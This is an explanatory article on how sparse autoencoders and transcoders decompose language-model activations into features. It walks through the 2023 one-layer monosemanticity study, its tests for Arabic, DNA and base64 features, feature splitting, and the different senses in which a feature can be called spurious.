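# What sparse autoencoder features capture in language models: symbolic computation, reasoning steps and spurious patterns

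## How a sparse autoencoder works, and when a feature matches a computation

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active units called features. Ideally each feature stands for one thing a person could name, such as Arabic script, a legal citation or an open bracket. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by analyzing its internals. It came into wide use after 2023, when Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023) applied it to small language models and found features that were easier to interpret than the models' own neurons. The public website Neuronpedia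 now hosts autoencoders for recent open models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

A feature that is easy to name may represent a variable that the model uses in its computation, or only a pattern in the text that happens to accompany that variable. To tell which, we need to know something about the autoencoder's input.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP works on one token position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list, applies a simple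 nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Many researchers think of attention as moving information between tokens and of MLPs as adding new information. But Grindrod (2026) notes in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that what each part does is still an open question.

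Studying a language model one neuron at a time, by checking what text activates each one, is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

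The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit many more that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, activity along one shows up faintly along others, which is called interference. Interference stays low as long as few concepts are present at once, and topics such as Hebrew, chess notation and tax law rarely appear together in a sentence of ordinary text.

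A neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still mixed concepts. They explain this with a toy case in which mixing contexts lowers the loss. The model has one on-off neuron and sees four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

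Researchers are again disputing how mixed neurons are. In an October 2026 essay, quoted at length in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the cat-and-car neuron simply detects a V shape. He estimated that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main function. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model as autoencoder features are. If these results hold up, they weaken one motive for training autoencoders, but they do not settle what any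 given feature stands for.

### The autoencoder, with a small example

Let x be the model's activation vector at one token. Bricken and colleagues took it from an MLP layer, Cunningham and colleagues mainly from the residual stream. The encoder turns x into a list of feature activations:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

W_e is a matrix with one row per feature, b_d and b_e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

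x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, written d_i, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of directions with the feature activations as weights. The full set of features is the dictionary, and it is usually much larger than the vector it describes. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets, over billions of activation vectors in their case, to minimise the average of

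L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, a dictionary this large could rebuild x in countless ways, most of them meaningless. The penalty favors combinations with a small total activation, which tend to involve few features. Each direction has length one because otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations to match.

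An invented case shows the parts at work. Let x have just two entries, and let the dictionary hold three features:

- "French text", with direction d₁ = (1, 0)
- "inside a bracket", with direction d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8)
- "plural noun", with direction d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8)

In this example, all offsets are zero and each row of W_e equals the matching direction. If the model represents "inside a bracket" with strength 5, then x = 5d₂ = (−3, 4). Multiplying x by the three rows gives −3, 5 and −1.4, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving (0, 5, 0). The decoder then returns 5d₂, which equals x. Both entries of x also change when a noun is plural, so neither entry alone represents "inside a bracket", but the second feature does.

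The same x has other exact reconstructions. Activations of 1.2, 6 and 1 also reconstruct (−3, 4), but they sum to 8.2, so with λ = 1 the loss is 8.2, compared with 5 for the single feature. The penalty also leads training to settle on activations that are systematically too small, a bias researchers call shrinkage. For example, if a small negative offset lowers the single feature's activation from 5 to 4.5, the squared error rises to 0.25 and the penalty drops to 4.5, for a total loss of 4.75, which is lower than the exact reconstruction's loss of 5.

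The autoencoder does worse when two concepts occur together. If French text is also present with strength 2, x becomes (−1, 4). With the offsets back at zero, the encoder returns (0, 3.8, 0). The French feature is off although the text is French, the bracket feature is too low, and the squared error is 2.56. Real activation vectors have far more dimensions, but the example shows how much the method depends on concepts being rare. Bricken and colleagues let the encoder rows differ from the decoder directions partly for this reason. In their trained autoencoders, features with similar decoder directions had encoder rows that pointed further apart than those directions, which reduced the crosstalk.

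### Other dictionaries, and attribution graphs

TopK autoencoders avoid shrinkage by dropping the L1 penalty, so the loss is just the squared error. The encoder instead keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) lists the removal of shrinkage and direct control over the number of active features among TopK's advantages. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which applies autoencoders to reasoning models, uses TopK for the same reasons. In the bracket example, TopK with k = 1 returns the full 5. JumpReLU, another common choice, gives each feature a threshold, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. With a threshold of 1, the 5 stays 5 and a stray 0.3 becomes 0.

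Each of these autoencoders describes the activations at one place in the model. A transcoder instead takes the input of a layer (in practice an MLP layer) and learns to predict the layer's output, so its features describe what the layer computes. Grindrod gives the example of an imaginary layer that deals mostly with word forms. A transcoder for that layer would have mostly features about word forms, while an autoencoder would also have to cover everything else in the activations. Grindrod adds that the difference is one of emphasis, since in practice the two kinds of dictionary overlap a good deal.

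In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, so the predicted output of an MLP is the sum of what all features up to that layer write to it. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives what they call a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the largest version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure leaves out the easy cases.

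Ameisen and colleagues use the replacement model to draw attribution graphs, which show, for one prompt, which features influenced which others and the output. The nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate output tokens, and error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The weight of an edge is the activation of the source feature times the strength of its connection to the target, and a feature's incoming edges add up to its total input before the threshold. This addition works because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their values on that prompt. For example, the model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group, through features that promote the word's first letter, to features that promote "DAG".

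Such a graph doesn't show why attention moved information from those three words and not from others. Full graphs can have millions of edges. Pruning makes them readable, but typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%. More fundamentally, the replacement model might reach the original's answer by a different mechanism, so the team changes a feature's direction inside the original model and checks whether later features and the output shift as the graph predicts. Across their prompts, the results mostly agreed qualitatively with the graphs.

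### What "this feature is X" can mean

Training produces features without names, so a person or another language model labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. The claim that a feature *is* X can mean at least three things, some much stronger than others. Suppose someone has labelled a feature "bracket depth", the number of brackets open at a given point in a text.

The weakest reading is that the feature fires when X is present, for example that it is active inside brackets and inactive elsewhere. The evidence for this is a collection of activating examples, but it has to show both what Bricken and colleagues call specificity (when the feature is on, the context is usually there) and sensitivity (when the context is there, the feature is usually on). The examples should also cover the whole range of activation, since a feature can respond to one thing when strongly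 active and to a mixture when weakly active. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that automates part of this check. A language model writes a description of the feature from sample texts, then uses it to predict the feature's activation on new texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. For the first five features in one of their dictionaries, the scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, which shows that a plausible description can predict activation poorly. The highest-scoring feature was described as the number 5 with some activity on personal names.

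A stronger reading is that the feature carries the value of X, here the bracket depth. It would then have to distinguish depth two from depth three, either by its level of activation or together with features for other depths. Activating examples cannot establish this, because depth in ordinary text correlates with simpler quantities, such as the number of opening brackets so far. It helps to compare strings that have the same depth but different numbers of opening brackets. For example, "((a)(b" and "((ab" both end at depth two, but the first has three opening brackets and the second has two. A feature that tracks depth should activate equally at the end of both strings, unlike one that counts opening brackets. Another test is to change the text but not the depth, by replacing the words inside the brackets or swapping round brackets for square ones. The activation should then stay the same.

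In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) turn these ideas into criteria for reasoning, a much vaguer concept. A feature counts as a genuine reasoning feature only if it is much more active on reasoning than on other text, stays mostly inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and stays active when reasoning is paraphrased without changing its logic. To test the second criterion, they use token injection, inserting the few tokens that most strongly activate a feature into unrelated text and measuring how much its activation rises. The criteria are deliberately strict, but they cover only what activates a feature, so a feature could meet all of them and still play no part in producing the model's answer.

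The strongest reading is that the model uses the feature to compute with X. This needs separate evidence because the autoencoder's loss depends only on activations, not on the model's predictions. As Bricken and colleagues acknowledge, its features could in principle reflect structure in the text that is irrelevant to what the network does. Since training did not use the features' effects on the model's output, those effects are a good independent check.

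Researchers test whether a feature matches a computation by intervening on it. In ablation, they set the feature to zero and measure what changes. They run the model up to the relevant layer, replace x with x − f_i(x)d_i, and let the model finish. Subtracting only that feature, rather than substituting the whole reconstruction, preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that fires on apostrophes, the logit for "s" fell most, as expected if the model uses the feature to continue words like "let's". In steering, researchers add or subtract the feature's direction while the model runs. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, pinned a feature at the highest value they had observed and sampled text from the altered model. In patching, researchers run the model on two sentences that differ in one respect and copy the feature values from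 one run into the other.

None of these is decisive alone. An ablation may have little effect because neighbouring features carry the same information. Grindrod calls steering somewhat artificial, because a visible effect usually requires activations well above the normal range, which often break the model. Even a clear effect on the output may not show that the feature represents the computation being tested. Ma and colleagues give the example of a feature that detects the word "wait". Steering it may make the model write "wait" more often, and so change the style of its answers, even if the feature doesn't represent any reconsideration. For bracket depth, a convincing result would be specific. Shifting the representation from depth two to depth one should make the model close one bracket instead of two and then continue the sentence.

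*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* sets out and questions the view that a big enough catalogue of features would describe a model's entire computation. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether models are in some basic sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. We don't have to settle these questions to ask whether a model uses a particular feature to track bracket depth.

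### Three things called "spurious"

Critics often call a feature spurious when it fails one of these tests, but the word covers three different faults that need different remedies.

Sometimes a label is wrong because the feature responds to a surface cue, a word or stylistic pattern that accompanies a behaviour but can also appear without it. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is far more active on long worked solutions than on one-line answers, and names it "checking one's own work". But the feature fires on the word "wait", and just as strongly when the text is "wait for me at the bus stop". Counterexamples like this show that the feature detects the word rather than the behaviour, and relabelling it corrects the mistake.

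A learned shortcut is a fault in the model. For example, a hospital might train a classifier to flag urgent messages. If most urgent messages in the training data arrived at night, the classifier might learn to flag any message with a timestamp after midnight. An autoencoder trained on this classifier could then find a feature for late timestamps. That label would be correct, and ablating the feature would change the classifier's output, so the strongest reading would hold, namely that the model uses the time in its computation. Only the link between the time and urgency would be spurious. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a real image classifier that had learned to associate noodles with woks. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture made it misclassify the picture 45% of the time. Fixing a shortcut requires changing the model or its training data, because relabelling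 a feature doesn't change what the model computes.

With an autoencoder artefact, the fault lies in the dictionary. Say a model marks every animal name along one common direction, horses included. A dictionary trained on it has an "animal" feature that is active on cats, dogs and goats but not on "horse", because a separate "horse" feature writes the animal direction along with its own and so saves the cost of a second activation. Anyone who read the "animal" feature as a rule in the model would conclude that the model makes an exception for horses, when the sparsity penalty made it. (The name for this pattern is feature absorption.)

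Artefacts are hard to identify from a single dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that many of their dictionaries contained a cluster of features that fired on roughly one token in ten million and almost never made sense. They judged that the cluster came from the autoencoder's training and was not a property of the model. Nanda replicated their work on another one-layer model and found a similar cluster, which contained more than half the features. Nearly all the features in this cluster had the same encoder direction. The direction formed again under different random seeds, which suggested to Nanda that it was a fact about the model, though Nanda could not interpret it.

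## What the 2023 one-layer study found

Bricken and colleagues looked for features in a one-layer transformer, which is about the simplest language model that has an MLP. The MLP has 512 neurons, and they trained the model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text with a strong scientific slant. Only the conversion to logits comes after the MLP, so a feature's effect on each logit is almost proportional to its activation, and the researchers could estimate that effect from the weights. All the features describe the same MLP, so none of them can be the input to another within a single prediction. The study could therefore find variables that the model detects and acts on, but not a chain of intermediate steps.

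The team trained the autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors sampled from 40 million passages. The dictionaries ranged from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072. The team chose autoencoders over stronger dictionary-learning algorithms because they worried that those might recover information that the model itself can't extract. An autoencoder is structured much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping concepts. They also trained a second language model from a different random starting point to see whether the same features would form. From the main dictionary of 4,096 features, they set aside 168 that never fired on 100 million tokens and 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million, which left 3,636.

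### Four features under test

The team examined four features in detail. They respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. To test them, the researchers needed an independent measure of whether a piece of text really was Arabic or DNA. They used a score they call a proxy:

log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

P(s) is the probability of the string s in the data as a whole, calculated from how common each token is. P(s | context) is its probability in a particular context. For DNA, the researchers assumed a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, so each letter has probability 1/4. For base64, each character has probability 1/64. A single token can make this proxy misleading. For example, "CAT" has probability 1/64 under the DNA assumption. If it accounts for one in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text (an invented figure),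 the ratio is about 1,600, so the proxy would indicate DNA even in a headline about pets. The researchers therefore always scored at least two tokens together. For Arabic and Hebrew, they could rely on Unicode, which reserves separate ranges of character codes for each script.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when the activation is above 5. Bricken's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, which reprints the study, lists three possible reasons for the weak activations on other text. The proxy for Arabic text may be wrong, since it doesn't count the spaces and punctuation in an Arabic passage as Arabic. The model may be wrong, since it is very weak and many Arabic characters take up two tokens.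 Or the dictionary may be too small, so that concepts without their own feature weakly activate many others. Only the last would be a fault of the autoencoder. The researchers did not separate the three, but they point out that weak activations have little effect on the output. Most of the feature's total activation comes from Arabic text.

The feature also misses some Arabic. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different Arabic feature fired on those five. When a character takes up two tokens, the main feature usually fires only on the last one, and another feature fires on the first. Because the dictionary splits Arabic text among several features, studying the main feature alone could give the false impression that the model overlooks the Arabic definite article. Even so, across 40 million tokens the main feature's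 activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the proxy.

To find out whether the model uses the feature, the researchers first multiplied its direction by the weights that lead from the MLP to the logits. Most tokens came out near zero, but a small, separate group of Arabic characters and fragments of them came out much higher. Weights alone can be misleading, for instance if the feature is active only where other features have already made those tokens very unlikely. So the researchers also ablated the feature, and the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, whether the feature had been strongly or moderately active. The only predictions that improved were of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. When the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and pinned the feature at its highest observed value, the model continued the list with Arabic text.

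No single neuron picks out Arabic text as this feature does. The researchers checked the 20 texts that most strongly activate each neuron and found only one Arabic example across all the neurons. The feature's direction draws on many neurons, 27 of them with weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value. The neuron whose activity best matches the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

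The other three features passed similar tests, with some differences. The table gives each feature's correlation with its proxy and with the most similar feature in the second model.

| Feature | Correlation with proxy | Correlation with closest feature in second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |

Where the DNA feature and its proxy disagree, the feature is usually right. For example, the feature fires on "TGG AGT", which the proxy rejects because of the space. The feature also fires on the characters "'-" in "5'-TCT", a notation that introduces a DNA sequence. A feature that only detected the letters A, T, C and G would not fire on those characters. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting the letters that follow, so "DNA comes next" is a better label for it than "DNA".

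The low figure for base64 also seems to result mostly from flaws in the proxy. Hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F, score highly on the base64 proxy, but the model has a different feature for them. Base64 is also harder to distinguish from other text than Arabic is. For example, the token "fr" is both a plausible piece of base64 and a common abbreviation for French.

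These tests support the weakest reading of "this feature is X", that the feature fires when the context is present, at least at high activations. They also support the strongest, that the model uses the feature to choose the next token. They barely address the reading in between, that a feature carries the value of a variable, because "this is Arabic" is either true or false, and no test involves anything comparable to telling bracket depth two from depth three.

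### How typical they are

The researchers picked these four features because they are easy to check. To learn about the rest, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. For each item, Jermyn formed an interpretation and then judged how well it fitted examples from different parts of the activation range. Each rating was out of 14 points and covered Jermyn's confidence in the interpretation, its fit with the activating tokens, its fit with the tokens that the item promotes, and its specificity. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that Jermyn could not form an interpretation. The sample was small, with 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons.

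The team checked a larger sample automatically, using a method like that of Cunningham and colleagues, with Anthropic's language model Claude writing the descriptions and predicting the activations. Claude's predictions were better for features than for neurons. Claude also used the descriptions to judge which tokens a feature or neuron would make more likely, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

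Half or more of the test snippets came from text chosen because it contained the feature or the tokens most associated with it. In the appendix, the researchers reweighted the scores to match ordinary text, and many features then scored close to zero. Features typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so even rare false positives can outnumber real activations. If a feature fires once in 100,000 tokens and its description wrongly predicts activity once in 1,000, there will be 100 false positives for every real activation. The researchers consider this scoring too harsh because it rewards descriptions of what a feature does *not* respond to. Still, the result suggests that many descriptions capture what a feature's activating examples have in common but aren't precise enough to find those examples in ordinary text.

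Ratings of individual features leave open how much of the MLP's work the dictionary covers as a whole. To estimate this, the team replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the model's prediction loss. They then calculated

share recovered = (L_without − L_replaced) / (L_without − L_original)

where L_without is the loss with the MLP's activations set to zero. For the main dictionary the share was 79%. If the original loss were 3.0 and the loss without the MLP 4.0, for example, the loss with the reconstruction would be 3.21. The largest dictionary, trained with a weak sparsity penalty, reached 94.5%.

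These figures make the dictionaries look better than they are. In the appendix, the team calls the percentage an overestimate, since a model with its MLP switched off may be an especially poor baseline. In informal experiments, they reached similar percentages by training a new model with a much smaller MLP. They also expect a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would take more features than the last. The calculation also includes every feature, even those that nobody can interpret.

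To test whether the features were accidents of one training run, the researchers compared them with features from the second model, which was trained separately. For each feature in the main dictionary, they looked for the feature in the second model whose activations were most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Low correlations don't necessarily mean that the models differ, since the two dictionaries may have split the same information into features in different ways.

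Two features can also have the same function even when most of their weights differ. Each model has a feature that fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and predicts the full stop that follows it. The two features' activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the logits are negatively correlated. The full stop is the only token that both features promote strongly. The remaining weights look like interference from other features, and they probably matter little because they affect tokens that were already very unlikely after "pone".

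The two models have the same architecture and learned from the same text, so the features they share might reflect the text rather than anything the models do with it. The team tried to rule this out using a copy of the model with shuffled weights. They also noted that their earlier models, which used a different type of neuron, had neurons for base64, hexadecimal and all-caps text. They considered the features' effects on the output stronger evidence.

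### What the features respond to

Most of the common features are either context features or token-in-context features. A context feature, like those for DNA and Arabic, fires throughout a certain type of text. A token-in-context feature fires on a particular token only in a certain type of text, for example, on "the" in mathematics or "<" in HTML. The researchers had not expected so many token-in-context features. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the".

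These features differ in which words they make more likely as well as where they fire. The smallest dictionary has one feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which promotes general words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". A dictionary of 16,384 features has narrower versions. The one for machine learning texts promotes "dataset" and "classifier", the one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for gravitation and field theory promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

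The label "'the' in mathematics" is also slightly wrong. The feature fires most strongly on "the", but it also fires on "this" and "special". The rest of a noun phrase tends to follow each of these words, so the feature seems to mark a position in the sentence. Bricken and colleagues point out that every feature in a one-layer model can be described both by what activates it and by what it makes more likely. As with the DNA feature, the second description sometimes gives the better label. Of the token-in-context features described in the study, this one comes closest to a grammatical variable, though only for mathematical text.

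Some features respond to fixed sequences. One predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". In the larger dictionaries, a series of features reproduces part of the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which appears in the licences of much open-source software. These features are nearly binary and respond to hardly anything else. They look like stored text rather than a rule the model could apply to a new sentence.

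So many features concern the next token partly because of where they are in the model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), by members of the same team, describes features from an eight-layer model. Those in the last layer resembled the one-layer model's features and often fired on single tokens. Earlier layers had more abstract features, such as one for causes of death and another for the comma between an "if" clause and its consequence. The team was only moderately confident in these labels, and the examples are not representative because the search focused on features relevant to safety. Still, they suggest that a one-layer model, whose only MLP comes right before the output, is a poor place to look for features more abstract than next-token predictions.

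### Why one base64 feature becomes three

Larger dictionaries have more features for a given context, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. A dictionary of 512 features has one for base64, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. A dictionary of 4,096 has three, and one of 16,384 has many more. The three base64 features are a good test of whether feature splitting reveals something about the model, because base64 follows exact rules.

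Base64 splits every three bytes of data (24 bits) into four groups of six bits. Each group is a number from 0 to 63, which selects one of 64 characters. Three spaces, for example, become the numbers 8, 2, 0 and 32, which stand for "ICAg". If the data are random, each character is independent of the one before it.

One of the three features fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. They promote nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature promotes digits much less. This difference comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. In random base64, a digit is as likely after another digit as after a letter, but the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, so it cuts "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". A single-digit token can't be followed by another, because the tokenizer would have merged the two.

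The digit feature reflects a rule that exists in the tokens but not in the characters. It isn't spurious in any of the three senses, because its label is accurate, the model's prediction is correct, and the pattern is not an artifact of the dictionary. But the feature is not evidence that the model has learned anything about how base64 works, and someone would have to look at the tokens to discover this.

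The third feature followed no obvious rule. It responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", the base64 encoding of six spaces, which gave the researchers their first clue. They then decoded the strings that most strongly activate each of the three features, and only the third feature's strings contained readable text. The model apparently distinguishes base64 that encodes text from base64 that encodes other data, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for. It could do this without decoding anything, by recognizing enough of the fragments that are common in encoded text, such as "ICAg".

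Splitting also explains some features that at first looked like mistakes. The smaller dictionaries have many features that fire on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These seemed out of place because the model can learn what usually follows "P" through a direct path from the current token to the output, without an MLP. In larger dictionaries, the "P" feature splits into many features that fire on "P" in different contexts and promote different continuations. The single feature seems to be an average of these, and anyone who had only the small dictionary would have mistaken it for something in the model.

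Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, which an unlimited dictionary would find, and that smaller dictionaries give useful but coarser summaries of it. Features with similar effects on the output have similar directions, so a dictionary that is too small merges them first. As the dictionary grows, features can merge as well as split, so they do not form a neat tree. The researchers also concede that there may be no correct number of features, for instance if some concepts take up several dimensions instead of a single direction.

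Direct evidence for an ideal set of features has been hard to find. Anthropic reports that its team first trained dictionaries on small networks that recognize handwritten digits, before turning to language models. Many of the features matched one particular way of drawing a digit. The researchers hoped that beyond some dictionary size, adding features would bring little improvement, which would have suggested that they had found them all. They found no such size, and they could not tell whether the features were real parts of the network or just clusters of similar images. In the language models, too, they found features that made sense but no clear sign that these were the true ones or that the list was complete.

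### Features linked through the text

Features can also produce a sequence of tokens together. One feature makes certain tokens more likely, the model writes one of them, and that token activates another feature at the next step. Bricken and colleagues compare these groups of features to finite state automata, which are simple machines that are always in one of a fixed number of states and move between them according to the symbols they read.

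In the simplest case a feature leads back to itself. The base64 feature promotes tokens like "Qg" and "zA", which are plausible base64 and so activate it again. The next simplest case has two features, which together write the names that programmers give to constants, such as `ARRAY_MAX_VALUE`. As a transition table, with a row for each state:

| Active feature | Fires on | Makes more likely | Next feature |
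|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | a word in capitals, such as `ARRAY` | an underscore | Underscore |
| Underscore | `_` | another word in capitals | Capitals |

This example treats each word as one token for simplicity. After `ARRAY`, the capitals feature is active and promotes the underscore. Once written, the underscore becomes part of the input and activates the second feature. That feature promotes another word in capitals, such as `MAX`. Going through the two rows again adds the second underscore and `VALUE`, completing `ARRAY_MAX_VALUE`. The table has no row for the end of a name, so a machine that followed it strictly would never stop.

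Two features for Chinese plausibly represent whether the text is in the middle of a character or between two characters, which no single token defines. Common Chinese characters have their own token, while the tokenizer splits rarer ones in two. One feature fires on first halves and promotes second halves. The other fires on second halves and complete characters, and promotes first halves and complete characters. Second halves and complete characters are different tokens, but exactly the same things can follow them. This matches the definition of a state in automata theory, where two histories lead to the same state if they allow the same continuations.

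"Towards Monosemanticity" describes a system of four features that generates HTML, which marks the parts of a page with tags such as `<div>` for a block and `<span>` for a stretch of text. The first feature fires on the opening `<` and predicts the tag's name. The second fires on the name and predicts the closing `>`. The third fires on `>` and predicts whitespace, and the fourth fires on whitespace and predicts a new `<`. One pass through this loop might produce `<div>`, a line break with some indentation, and the start of `<span>`. A separate group of features produces chat logs, in which `<` introduces a user's name, so which features fire depends on the type of text as well as the last symbol.

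The loop of four HTML features is not enough by itself to generate valid HTML, though Bricken describes the features as working together to do so. As the researchers acknowledge, the loop has no state for what comes after extra information in a tag, such as the `href` that holds a link's address. HTML also requires a page to close its tags in the reverse of the order it opened them, so after `<div>` and `<span>`, the `</span>` has to come before the `</div>`. A loop of four states has no record of which tags are open. The model may get some of that information from earlier text through attention, but these four features don't account for it.

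Even loops that fit the text well are much weaker than a program the model has learned. In an ordinary circuit, one part of a network passes information to another. Here, the only link between one feature and the next is the text the model writes. If a person types an underscore, the underscore feature fires just as it does when the model writes one. The state is in the text, and the features respond to it afresh at each step. For the capitals and underscores, a simple list of which tokens tend to follow which would produce much the same alternation.

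The features also did not adapt to one another during training. The model predicted the next token of existing text and never had to continue its own output. Each feature formed because it improved predictions on its own. Capitals and underscores alternate because programmers write constants that way. Bricken and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own output, might produce features that do adapt to one another through the text.

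Finally, the simple examples come from the smallest dictionary, which has only 512 features. In larger dictionaries, the central features split and the systems become much more complicated. The "P" feature also looked simple in a small dictionary but turned out to be a blend of many features. So the two rows of the table may summarize well what the model does with names in capitals without being the rule it applies.

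### What the study left open

The researchers reported that labels fit strong activations better than weak ones. Many features made sense across their whole activation range, but some made sense only in the top 60% and quickly became hard to interpret below that. One possible reason is that the learned direction is slightly off. At an angle of 20 degrees to the correct direction, a feature would still register 94% of the concept's strength, but it would also respond weakly to unrelated concepts. Most activations are weak, so a feature's label is least reliable in the range where the feature is usually active. The researchers argued that strong activations account for most of the effect on the output, which is a reasonable defence in a one-layer model.

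The detailed tests also covered only features with a simple definition. A feature for text about fantasy games can't be checked against anything like a Unicode range, so the evidence for most features consists of the ratings, the automated scores and the recorded effects of ablation. A one-layer model is also much simpler than the models people use. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) write in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a major concern at the time was that the method might not be feasible for state-of-the-art models. Eight months after the one-layer study, they published features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use.

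It is harder to tell whether token-in-context features are real. Some clearly make sense. "Die" is an article in German and a verb in English, so a model has good reason to treat the two differently. It is less clear why a model would need a separate feature for "the" in physics when it could combine one for "the" with one for physics. Bricken suggests that either the model combines separate features and the dictionary wrongly merges them, or the model has a separate representation for the pair, at least in part.

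The sparsity penalty gives some reason to suspect that the dictionary merges directions the model represents separately. Suppose the model represents "the" and "physics" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Two separate features can reconstruct this exactly, with activations that sum to 2. A single feature that points halfway between them can also do so, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The merged feature incurs a smaller penalty, so the dictionary will tend to learn it if the pair is common enough to justify a feature.

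Bricken and colleagues nevertheless think that the model does, to some extent, have separate features for the same word in different contexts, because they allow sharper predictions. In a one-layer model, the effects of separate features on the logits simply add up. Suppose the best prediction raises the logit of "Lagrangian" by 4 after "the" in a physics text, by 1 after "a" in a physics text, and by nothing in other texts. A physics feature that adds 1 after "a" also adds 1 after "the". A general feature for "the" can't supply the missing 3, because it would also add 3 in cookery books. A feature for "the" in physics texts can add 3 there without affecting other texts. This shows why such features would be useful to the model, but not that it has a hundred of them for a single word. The argument also applies less to deeper models, where later layers can combine "the" and "physics" before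 the model makes its prediction.

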